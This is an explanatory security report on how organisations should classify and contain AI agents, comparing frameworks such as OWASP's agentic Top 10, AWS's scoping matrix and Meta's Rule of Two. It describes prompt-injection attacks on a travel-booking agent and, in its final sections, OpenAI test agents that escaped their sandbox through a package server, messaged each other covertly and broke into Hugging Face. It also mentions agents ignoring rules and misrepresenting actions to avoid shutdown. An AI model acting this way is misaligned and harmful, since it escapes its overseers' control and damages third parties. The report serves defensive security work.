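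This argument is convincing for the organisation under attack, which doesn't need to know whether a person or an agent is guessing its passwords, but less so for the organisation that runs the agent. McKerchar partly concedes this, noting that authorising a model to attack one target does not confine it to that target. The article also treats a model's guardrails, once a matter for researchers, as an operational concern for security teams, whereas laptop policies do not include an assessment of the device's judgement.

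The governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) want existing security frameworks to cover agents. In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations not to treat AI security as a standalone discipline, because AI systems run on ordinary software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT. When CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and a co-author, announced the guidance, it listed alignment with existing frameworks as the first recommendation.

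The agencies warn that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for agents, that security tools for agents have gaps, and that current threat catalogues may miss some attacks unique to agents. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, whereas few organisations would restrict conventional endpoints such as laptops in this way.

Under the test, the workload view is right about the machine, which needs the same patches, scans and network rules whether or not it runs an agent. But detection has to change for actions that take place off the machine. The view is weakest on responsibility. Docusign's comment to NIST included a scenario in which a $1 million contract renewal goes through without a checkpoint, and the administrator who maintains the server is not the right person to decide whether an agent may sign that contract.

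### Agents as identities

An identity is the record a computer system uses to recognise a person or program and decide what it may do. Companies already manage many identities that do not belong to people, such as a backup program's account. Wallsten and Oh Lam describe a large group of commenters, including Okta and the OpenID Foundation, who want agents to have their own verifiable credentials, with limited authority that a company can revoke at machine speed.

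The best argument for a separate category is that accounts matter more than machines for an agent that acts online. The agent keeps the same accounts when it changes machines, so suspending them stops it from using them anywhere. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) describes the controls that the identity industry now proposes, including a human owner for each agent, access that lasts only as long as the agent needs it, and enforcement outside the agent. Mark McClain, who runs the identity company SailPoint, argues that traditional administration is inadequate and that systems must check agents' actions in real time.

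Giving an agent a human owner would solve much of the accountability problem, but only if the agent has its own login. If it works in an employee's logged-in browser, both the airline and the company's identity software attribute its actions to the employee. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Better Identity Coalition's answer is scoped delegation, in which a person passes a limited part of their authority to an agent. For this to work on the open web, the airline would also have to recognise the delegation.

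The main objection comes from within the identity field. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST’s AI security initiative shows where agent governance breaks* argues that access rules assume stable intent. An administrator can define a backup account's purpose when creating it, and that purpose may not change for years. But an agent works out what access it needs as it goes along. If the administrator grants everything the agent might need, the limits restrict little, but if they grant only what seems likely, the agent will often get stuck. Real-time checks help, but somebody has to specify which actions suit which task. A login check can confirm only the agent's identity, so a hijacked agent will pass it.

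Some commenters also have a financial interest in this view. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several are promoting their own designs for agent identity, and that every other company will have to build for whichever design NIST chooses. They add that a voluntary standard can gain force when courts use it to judge negligence or insurers use it to set terms. The identity view may still be right, but a company should be cautious when someone who sells identity software recommends it as the solution to the company's agent problem.

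Agents need different account rules from backup programs, with shorter grants of access and a record of who delegated what. The team that manages accounts can write and enforce these rules, so under the test, these differences support a new type of account within identity management rather than a separate threat category.

### Agents as insiders

An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it or makes a damaging mistake. Ericsson described agents as "new insiders" in a comment to NIST, and the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, warned of a synthetic insider threat. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the comparison more narrowly, for a compromised agent that steals data or disables defences while appearing to work normally.

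The comparison is useful because it focuses on what happens after login. A firewall does little against someone already inside, so companies divide sensitive jobs between employees, require a second signature and record who opens which files. The same measures suit the travel agent. One agent could search for flights while another pays, and a person could approve anything over $700.

Dividing a job between agents may protect a company less than dividing it between people, because copies of one model tend to share weaknesses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval by multiple agents for actions with moderate stakes, and a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. Approval by several agents provides much less protection if they all run on the same model.

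Irregular, which tests AI models' hacking abilities for their developers, objects to the comparison more directly. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* accepts that insider risk is usually part of an organisation's threat model, but describes models as posing "a very different type of risk, with different patterns of benign activity". Teams that look for malicious employees watch for signs such as unusual working hours, mass downloads and grievances against the employer. An agent may work at all hours and read thousands of files as part of its job. It has no grievances, and the prospect of dismissal or prosecution does not deter it.

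Irregular found that monitoring AI agents is hard when some models in its own tests attacked real systems outside the simulation. These attacks occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Existing monitoring tools also flagged most of the models' legitimate actions, because the models had been assigned to hack.

Most companies have an easier problem than Irregular. An AI agent that books travel, for example, has no reason to probe a network for weaknesses, so even one attempt would stand out. Irregular also had a reason to stress the difficulty, since it was explaining why it had missed something. It believes better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind, but doubts this will remain true as models become stronger.

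Irregular's point about third parties applies more widely. Most security systems protect an organisation from outsiders and sometimes from its own staff, but tools for protecting outsiders from the organisation's own agent are limited. Companies already try to stop infected computers on their networks from sending spam, but spam is easier to recognise than a polite email from a real account that asks a supplier to change its bank details.

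Access controls designed for insiders therefore work fairly well for agents, but methods for detecting insider threats mostly do not. Responsibility also differs, because a company can discipline an employee who ignores a rule, but when an agent ignores one, a person has to answer for it. Comparing agents to insiders does not settle who that person is.

### Agents as a category of their own

The Future of Life Institute argues that the threats from agents differ in kind from those of other software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the software trade group BSA told NIST that four things are unique to agents: they act on the world without step-by-step direction, switch between tools in ways that are hard to cover with fixed policies, retain information that attackers can poison, and do not behave the same way every time.

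These differences are real, but BSA's remedies are familiar. It recommends that businesses keep track of their agents, catalogue their permissions, verify the origin of their code and monitor them in real time. A competent security team already does all of this for its servers, so BSA's list supports an overlay more than a new category.

The definition of a security incident provides a stronger argument. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the definitions in US federal security law and in NIST's incident-response guide do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Microsoft is also among the companies that want NIST to extend its existing frameworks, so a company can hold both positions. The definition matters because it determines when a company has to preserve evidence, call in its response team and notify others. A company may do none of these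 things if an event does not count as an incident.

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have since defined such cases. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026, introduces the "SI control incident". SI stands for super intelligence, but the document defines an SI agent in almost the same words that NIST used for an AI agent system in January. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action, so the definition excludes prompt injection.

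Suppose a company tells its AI travel agent to buy only from three approved airlines, and the records show a purchase from a reseller. That purchase could have any of three causes.

| Why the agent used the reseller | Type of event | Who should act first | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee told it to | Breach of company policy by a person | The employee's manager | Speak to the employee and review who may instruct the agent |
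| Text on a web page told it to | Prompt injection | The security team | Cancel the card and find other agents that read the page |
| The approved airlines had no seats, and the model ignored the rule | Uninstructed action by the agent | The agent's owner, with the model's developer | Pause the agent and enforce the rule outside the model |

A single $650 ticket would probably be too minor to count as a control incident, but a purchasing agent's evasion of a spending limit across hundreds of orders might count as one. To find the cause in either case, investigators need the payment record and also what the model had read and what its user had asked for, which endpoint software does not normally record.

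The uninstructed case meets the test for a separate category because detection requires different evidence, and responsibility extends to a developer who may never have had access to the company's systems. The response also differs. After a conventional intrusion, a security team removes the intruder, closes the entry route and restores the system. A control incident has no intruder to remove, and restarting the same agent with the same task may produce the same result. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume.

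This category covers incidents, not machines or software. The agencies' ten practices are voluntary and build on NIST's existing cybersecurity framework and incident-response guide. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although the agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A company with a simple booking agent could add uninstructed actions to its existing incident plan without setting up a new team.

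Responsibility for these incidents is still unclear. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. Remaining work includes updating the incident-response guide and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. For now, a company whose agent breaks a rule on its own can classify the event correctly without knowing whether the model's developer has a duty to help.

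## Which classification schemes exist, and what do they sort by?

The main schemes for classifying agents sort by the kind of attack or failure, the agent's autonomy, the combination of powers it holds, or the system's architecture. A company can use most of them whether or not it treats agents as a separate threat category. But they can produce conflicting results for the same agent, and few account for harm to outsiders or the model's capability.

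### By kind of attack or failure

OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes guidance on software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to it over more than a year, and the review board included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. For threat modelling, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP's work and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

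The descriptions below follow TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and, for the last entry, vendors' summaries. The examples apply them to the travel agent.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do | A hotel review makes it email a passport scan to a thief |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully, because of a vague request, excess access or poisoned input | Told to "sort out" a double booking, it cancels both flights |
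| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent reuses, expands or leaks access it has inherited | It opens the expenses system through the employee's login |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A compromised tool, prompt, plug-in or agent changes behaviour or exposes data | A fare-search plug-in copies every traveller's details |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code without proper isolation | It runs a script from a "fare calculator" page on the laptop |
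| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False stored information influences later decisions | A saved note that a dishonest reseller is "company-approved" affects every later trip |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept messages without checking who sent them | A fake airline agent sends it new payment details |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One agent's error spreads through connected agents | A wrong arrival date leads to the wrong hotel, car and meeting |
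| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People trust the agent too much and approve or reveal something they shouldn't | The user approves a non-refundable fare because the summary sounds confident |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent acts outside its intended scope | It ignores the rule to use approved airlines |

One event can fall under several entries. When a hotel review makes the agent email a passport scan, the review hijacks the agent's goal (ASI01), the agent misuses its email tool (ASI02), and it may do so through the employee's login (ASI03). Indusface, a security company, distinguishes ASI01, which redirects the agent during a task, from ASI06, which corrupts stored memory and affects later sessions. A review that also got the agent to save a false note would count as both. This overlap makes the entries unreliable for counting incidents, because two analysts could file the same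 theft differently, but it matters little to a team that uses the list to check its defences.

Many entries also share remedies. Fidelis Security, another vendor, finds that credential handling matters in ASI03, ASI05 and ASI10, and that limiting what one bad decision can affect matters in ASI01, ASI02, ASI07 and ASI08. By that count, work in these two areas would help with seven of the ten entries.

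Vendors disagree about what counts as a rogue agent under ASI10. Auth0, which sells login software, describes rogue agents as compromised agents. Indusface describes them as agents that go wrong without any attacker, and Fidelis Security includes both. The difference affects how a company responds, because NIST, NSA and CISA count an event as a control incident only if no adversary directed the agent's action. A company that records both kinds under ASI10 will have to separate them before it can follow the agencies' practices.

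The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners use five broader categories. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs, or from letting someone steal its identity. The procurement agent whose access an intruder inherited is an example. Design and configuration risks come from choices people make before the agent starts work. In the agencies' example, a customer-support agent checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can keep using the approvals from start-up, and weak separation between agents then lets the attacker reach billing and refunds.

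Behaviour risks cover agents that act in unexpected or harmful ways, such as taking a bad shortcut, misrepresenting their actions to avoid a shutdown, or following planted instructions. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside suppliers. A small planning error can make agents pass a task back and forth until the system runs short of resources, and other agents may then accept their faulty output as true. The agencies also note that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so a well-written description can lead them to choose a malicious tool. Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted, for example because several agents contributed to a payment decision and left only fragmentary logs.

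These categories overlap too. The agencies list confused deputies under privilege risks, but they also illustrate behaviour risks with one, the agent that deleted firewall logs for someone outside the IT group. Accountability differs from the other four categories because it concerns what investigators can find out afterwards. It is a useful category because none of OWASP's ten entries is about an agent whose actions nobody can explain.

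In the agencies' scenarios, the damage is to the organisation's own systems, money and data. The third parties discussed in these categories are suppliers of tools and components, not strangers whom the agent might harm.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft that NIST published in November, has a more general scheme. It sorts attacks on machine learning by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The scheme works for the hotel review, whose author wants a passport scan, but not for an agent that buys from a reseller because its approved airlines have no seats, since that case has no attacker.

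### By autonomy

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon Web Services, separates agency from autonomy. Agency is the range of actions a system is able and allowed to take, and autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person. The distinction helps in choosing controls, because permissions limit agency while human oversight limits autonomy.

AWS divides systems into four scopes and illustrates them with an agent that schedules meetings. In scope 1, "no agency", the agent looks up free times and a person makes the booking. In scope 2, "prescribed agency", the agent proposes a time and sends the invitation once the user approves. In scope 3, "supervised agency", the user asks for a meeting and the agent books the best slot without asking again. In scope 4, "full agency", the agent acts without a request. It reads a summary of an earlier meeting, finds that six people agreed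 to a session on Friday, and books it.

Each scope requires stricter controls than the last in six areas: identity, data and memory, logging, controls on the agent and its model, limits on its actions, and orchestration, which is the coordination of tools and agents. In scope 2, for example, a company should log each human approval. In scope 3, it should also record the agent's actions and reasoning, because there may be no approvals to review. AWS wants ordinary software outside the agent to enforce the limits, so that an attacker cannot remove them by manipulating the model.

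AWS places a system in scope 2 if a person approves each action beforehand, and in scope 3 if the system acts alone within set boundaries. A travel agent that can buy any ticket under $700 is therefore in scope 3. To keep it in scope 2, its user must approve every consequential action, but it is not always clear which actions those are. Payment is an obvious one, but giving the traveller's passport number to an unfamiliar website is also consequential, and the agent may do that before it reaches the payment page.

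AWS acknowledges that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse. But in its matrix the two rise together, from none in scope 1 to full in scope 4, so no scope fits these agents well. If a person approved each purchase, a travel-booking agent with access to every employee's mailbox and a company card would be in scope 2, and so would an agent that could use only one airline's website. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposes adding more dimensions.

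A low scope can also look safer than it is. AWS describes scope 1 systems as essentially read-only, but reading can be enough to leak data. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot leaked company data just by displaying an answer. AWS lists prompt injection among the dangers in scope 1, so even a read-only agent may need protection from hostile text.

The schemes also use terms differently. According to Aikido, a security vendor, OWASP's list introduces a principle of "least agency", which means giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. AWS would call this least autonomy. A policy that requires "least agency" should therefore state whether it limits what the agent can reach, how often it must ask for approval, or both.

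Zhang and colleagues sort agents into three levels. A Thinker (L1) reasons, plans and remembers. A Doer (L2) also uses tools to act on its surroundings. A Society (L3) consists of several agents that communicate and divide up work. The same fault can become more serious at higher levels. If a model invents a visa rule, an L1 agent gives a wrong answer, an L2 agent buys a useless ticket, and at L3 many other agents may repeat the mistake.

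The travel agent is a Doer whether or not its user approves each purchase. Zhang and colleagues present their levels as degrees of autonomy, but L1 and L2 differ in the agent's power to act, not in how closely it is supervised. So if a company stopped reviewing its agents' purchases, the agents would stay at the same level in this scheme but move from scope 2 to scope 3 in AWS's.

Zhang and colleagues also assign threats to levels, and a threat's level can differ from that of the agent it affects. They list indirect prompt injection under L1 because it corrupts reasoning, and confused deputy attacks under L2 because they misuse tools. The theft of the passport scan involves both. A security team that checked only L2 threats because it runs an L2 agent would miss how the thief gained control.

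### By combination of powers

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against building an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent read the private data and send it to the attacker.

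Removing any one of these powers stops the theft. If the travel agent cannot communicate with anyone outside, it cannot send the passport scan to the thief, even after reading a hostile review. If it has no private data, it has nothing worth stealing. If it never reads untrusted content, the thief cannot tell it what to send.

An agent with all three powers is therefore much more dangerous than an agent with any two. Removing any one power makes this kind of theft impossible, however many hostile pages the agent reads, whereas a filter or a better-trained model only lowers the chance that each hostile text succeeds.

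The power must be removed completely, however, which is hard. Willison considers the ways to send data out almost limitless. An agent can do it by loading an image or showing its user a link to click, so blocking the travel agent's email is not enough. A single tool can also supply more than one power. An inbox contains private data and messages from strangers, so an email assistant that can send replies has all three powers.

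Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously and needs at least a person's approval or another reliable check. Changing state means altering something outside the agent, such as a booking or a file. Adding this to [C] covers attacks in which no data leaves. For example, a hostile review could make the travel agent cancel its user's return flight without revealing any data to the attacker. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the addition because the lethal trifecta covers only data theft.

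One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web [A] and has access to the user's private information [B], so Meta restricts [C]. The user must confirm every action, such as making a reservation or paying a deposit. The assistant also may not visit web addresses it has constructed itself, which prevents it from putting private data in an address. Meta would let a research agent with [A] and [C] browse freely, but only in a restrictive sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions. A coding agent with [B] and [C] could change internal systems but would read only material from trusted authors.

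An agent can sometimes swap one property for another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet with [A] and [C], then loses its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because, if the agent could communicate again in the same session, any hostile instructions it had read earlier would still be in its input, along with the private data.

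Each of the three permitted pairs can still cause harm. Willison liked the rule without reservation at first but later added an exception for [A] with [C], because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change state may do damage even without private data. For instance, a travel-booking agent with no login could read a hostile page and submit hundreds of false reservations to a small hotel. The pair looks safe to the person running the agent because nothing of the user's is at risk.

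Agents with [B] and [C] can make serious mistakes without outside interference, such as deleting the wrong booking. They may also encounter hostile text in a source that somebody wrongly trusted, such as an email from a colleague's stolen account. The safety of agents with only [A] and [B] depends on the person who approves their actions, and Meta warns that users may confirm a request without reading it. These agents can also mislead their users, for instance by repeating a dishonest reseller's description of a flight.

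Meta acknowledges many of these limits, saying that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes, spam or excessive privileges, and that it should supplement least privilege. The rule is best understood as a way to prevent the most serious results of prompt injection, not as a test of whether an agent is safe.

Good evidence supports relying on design here instead of detection. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Human attackers in a competition with 500 participants defeated all 12.

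Models have become much harder to hijack since then, but the Rule of Two applies equally to a model that follows one hostile text in a thousand and one that follows one in ten. That is reasonable for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' emails, where even a low rate adds up. But a company might reasonably give all three powers to an agent that opens 30 pages to book a flight, if the card has a low limit and the airline allows free cancellation.

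### By architecture

NIST plans to sort agent systems by whether they contain one agent or several. The plan is part of a project to write control overlays, which adapt the security and privacy controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for agents might, for example, take an existing control on account access and specify how soon an agent's login should expire.

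NIST's overlays for agents do not exist yet. According to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the agency released a concept paper in August 2025 and proposed five overlays, covering single-agent systems, multi-agent systems, generative AI assistants, predictive AI and AI developers. As of 20 October 2026, the only draft text on the project's page was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, which covers uses such as screening job applications. The October update only changed the project's name, after an executive order directed US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

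Many companies had asked NIST for these overlays. Because the overlays are delayed, a company that follows SP 800-53 has to adapt the controls to its agents itself. Digital Health Insights reports that the overlays will assume that an organisation already has baseline controls such as account management and incident response. A company without these controls will not be able to use an overlay as a shortcut.

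The travel agent would probably come under the single-agent overlay, whose expected users include companies with coding assistants and similar tools. But the boundary may be hard to draw. NIST describes a multi-agent system as several agents that work together and coordinate their actions. Some products start temporary sub-agents to read individual pages, so the travel agent might be a single agent for a simple booking and a multi-agent system for a complicated one, and its buyer may not know this happens.

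Baek and colleagues include architecture as one of four dimensions in a taxonomy based on 66 studies. They write the taxonomy as:

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S stands for the surfaces that an attack affects, such as the agent's memory or tools. B stands for the trust boundaries, the interfaces through which hostile information or authority enters or spreads. P stands for the security properties that the attack violates, such as confidentiality. A stands for the architectures in which researchers have tested the attack. A threat can have several labels in each dimension.

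For the theft of the passport scan, S would include the agent's reasoning and its email tool. B would include the boundary between the agent and outside web content, P would include confidentiality, and A would include single-agent systems if researchers had tested the attack on one. This description gives more information than a single OWASP entry because it separates where the attack entered from what it damaged.

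The notation does not record the order of events. In one attack, a review might put a false note in the agent's memory that later makes the agent overpay. Another attack might start with a compromised payment tool that writes a false note to memory. If both attacks affect memory and payments and cross the same boundaries, they could receive the same labels, even though a defender would need to stop them in different places.

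The A dimension shows how much of the evidence comes from simple systems. In the 22 studies Baek and colleagues examined most closely, researchers concentrated on attacks against reasoning, memory and tools, mostly in single agents. They gave less attention to long tasks, complex multi-agent systems, and interactions between people and agents. These areas roughly match OWASP's entries on inter-agent communication, cascading failures and misplaced trust, so a company should treat those entries as informed warnings with less experimental evidence behind them. Baek and colleagues caution that their findings describe only the studies they selected, and that a missing architecture label does not mean an attack would fail on that architecture.

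### Where the schemes disagree about the travel agent

Small changes to the travel agent show which facts each scheme sorts by. The table leaves out the lists of attacks because most of their entries could apply to any version of the agent.

| Version of the travel agent | AWS | Zhang and colleagues | Meta | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for flights, with no login or private data | Scope 1 or 2 | L2 | [A] and [C], allowed | Single-agent |
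| Asks before every action of consequence | Scope 2 | L2 | [A] and [B], allowed | Single-agent |
| Buys any ticket under $700 without asking | Scope 3 | L2 | All three, needs supervision | Single-agent |
| Books a flight when a meeting abroad appears in the calendar | Scope 4 | L2 | All three, needs supervision | Single-agent |
| Uses one agent to search and another to pay | Depends on approvals | L3 | Depends on what the agents exchange | Multi-agent |

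The search-only agent falls between two of AWS's scopes. It changes nothing, as in scope 1, but it chooses its own route through the web, which scope 1 does not allow. Removing the approvals changes the AWS and Meta classifications but not the others.

The two schemes differ most when the work is split between two agents. Zhang and colleagues would move the system up to L3, the level with the most complex risks, while under Meta's rule the same change could make the system acceptable without constant supervision. If the search agent passes on only a price and a flight number in a fixed format, the paying agent never reads the hostile review, and neither agent has all three powers. If the search agent passes on free text, the review's instructions may come with it, and the separation achieves little. Each scheme reflects a real effect of the split, which can block one attack but also adds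 messages between agents that can go wrong.

The Five Eyes agencies are stricter than Meta. They advise keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably exclude an AI travel agent that handles passports and payment cards. Meta would allow that agent if the user confirms each action. A company must therefore judge how much it trusts its approval process, whichever scheme it adopts.

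### Harm to third parties and the capability of the model

Suppose the travel agent reserves seats on ten flights while comparing prices, then lets nine of the reservations lapse. Its user gets a cheap ticket, but the airline may be unable to sell those nine seats until then. OWASP's category of tool misuse might cover this, as might the "environmental damage" that Zhang and colleagues list at L2. Neither category indicates that the harmed party is an outsider, who cannot pause the agent or read its logs and may not know whom to contact.

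NIST, NSA and CISA come closest to filling this gap with their definition of a control incident. The agent is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. The harm can extend beyond hacking to unauthorised payments or unwanted contact with outsiders. An incident's severity depends partly on its effect on external systems. The agencies also want organisations to record near-misses and give affected third parties a way to report incidents.

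But this definition classifies events after they happen, so a company cannot use it to predict which of its agents are most likely to harm outsiders. It also excludes events directed by an adversary. If a hostile web page made the travel agent flood a small hotel with false reservations, that would not be a control incident, even though the hotel would suffer the same harm.

None of the rows in the table would change if the company replaced the travel agent's model with a much more capable one, even though greater capability can affect security. Newer models are often harder to hijack, which reduces the risk from hostile pages, but they may also be better at getting around a restriction that prevents them from completing a task.

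The second effect is a problem for schemes that classify an agent by the access its operator has given it. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to design controls assuming that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Meta's research agent lacks property [B] only as long as its sandbox keeps it away from private systems. If the model finds a way out of the sandbox, the agent may have all three properties while the company's records still list two.

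## How much does a sandbox reduce the danger?

A sandbox can protect the machine an agent runs on very well, but it protects everyone else only as far as its network rules hold. Whether they hold depends partly on the model inside. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox that the company had tested, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### What each layer of isolation stops

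Engineers build sandboxes from several layers, often one inside another. If the travel agent downloads and runs a "fare calculator" that turns out to be malicious, the layers around the calculator determine how far it gets.

| Layer | How it works | What it stops | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The operating system gives each running program its own memory, and extra rules can limit which files it opens | The calculator cannot read the memory of the user's password manager | Loose rules, since a program can normally open any file its user can |
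| Container | A group of processes gets its own view of files, other processes and the network | The calculator sees only the files in its container | A flaw in the operating system's kernel, which all containers on a machine share |
| Virtual machine | Software imitates a whole computer with its own kernel | The calculator can take over the imitation computer without reaching the real one | A flaw in the software that runs the imitation, or a folder that both computers share |
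| Separate network | The machine has no route to most other machines, or to any | The calculator cannot contact a thief, even if it controls the whole machine | Any connection that the network's rules permit |

A virtual machine is usually a stronger barrier than a container because it exposes less of the real computer's software to the program inside. But it uses more memory and starts more slowly, which matters to a company that runs thousands of short tasks. Micro virtual machines use less memory and start faster because they don't simulate most of the hardware an ordinary computer has.

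### Files and networks need separate protection

The first three layers mainly protect files and programs. Outbound network control restricts which outside addresses a system may contact, which limits where it can send data. If the travel agent runs in a virtual machine that holds only its user's passport scan, it cannot touch the other files on the laptop, but with unrestricted web access it can still send the scan to anyone. If it instead runs directly on the laptop and can contact only one airline, it cannot email the scan to a thief, but a careless command could delete the user's photographs.

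Few useful agents can work without any connections. Coding agents, for example, need packages, the ready-made software that most programs rely on. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) describes a common solution, in which agents may contact only a short list of package sites through a controlled intermediary. This is usually a server that downloads packages from the internet and keeps copies.

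A package server that a sandboxed agent can use is part of the sandbox's boundary. The server needs internet access to fetch packages, so an agent that can make it fetch other things has internet access too. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, similarly moved data out through a service that the network rules allowed. A security team that tests a sandbox should therefore check every permitted service as thoroughly as the sandbox itself, including what that service can contact.

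A shared service can also connect agents that are supposed to be separate. If one agent can leave something on a server where another can see it, the two can exchange messages even if the network rules don't let them contact each other directly. Both problems occurred at OpenAI.

### The test, the models and the missing safeguards

The models were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that university researchers built from real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. In each task, the model receives a known flaw and must develop a working attack. As in other capture-the-flag exercises, it proves the attack works by retrieving a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI was using the test to measure how well its models could hack before deciding what safeguards they needed.

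In its August technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release. The model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and its training had emphasised persistence and collaboration between agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, also took part.

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents also ran without the system prompts that tell customers' agents to stay within bounds and without the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had monitors to read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but did not run them on these evaluations.

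The remaining protection was the sandbox. Each agent worked in its own container, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact other agents. It could install packages through Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran on its own systems.

Hard tasks made trouble more likely. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to look for ways around the sandbox.

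### Two months of warnings

The problem had started in training, on ordinary office work. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to reach the internet through the package server, but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to reply, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet.

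People at both companies noticed parts of what followed.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent use the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The staff who led the response in July did not grasp the board's significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside OpenAI's research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym, and those on call advised that the test did not have to stop |
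| 5 July | After the package server went down, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, told JFrog about a flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It cut off the intruder's network access and announced the break-in on 16 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual account activity at OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
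| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The two companies compared notes and linked their investigations |

The decision to resume testing on 7 July looks like the most serious mistake. OpenAI had fixed the faults it knew about, but it again gave similar agents access to the same kind of server. The agents were back on the internet by the next day.

### What the agents reached

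The agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package server, the only service they could contact. They also set up a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined this period for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

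Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They took full control of at least one machine, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of other machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running code on a single server to high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

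*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's post-mortem, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a related test, though they also read technical records of searches. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed.

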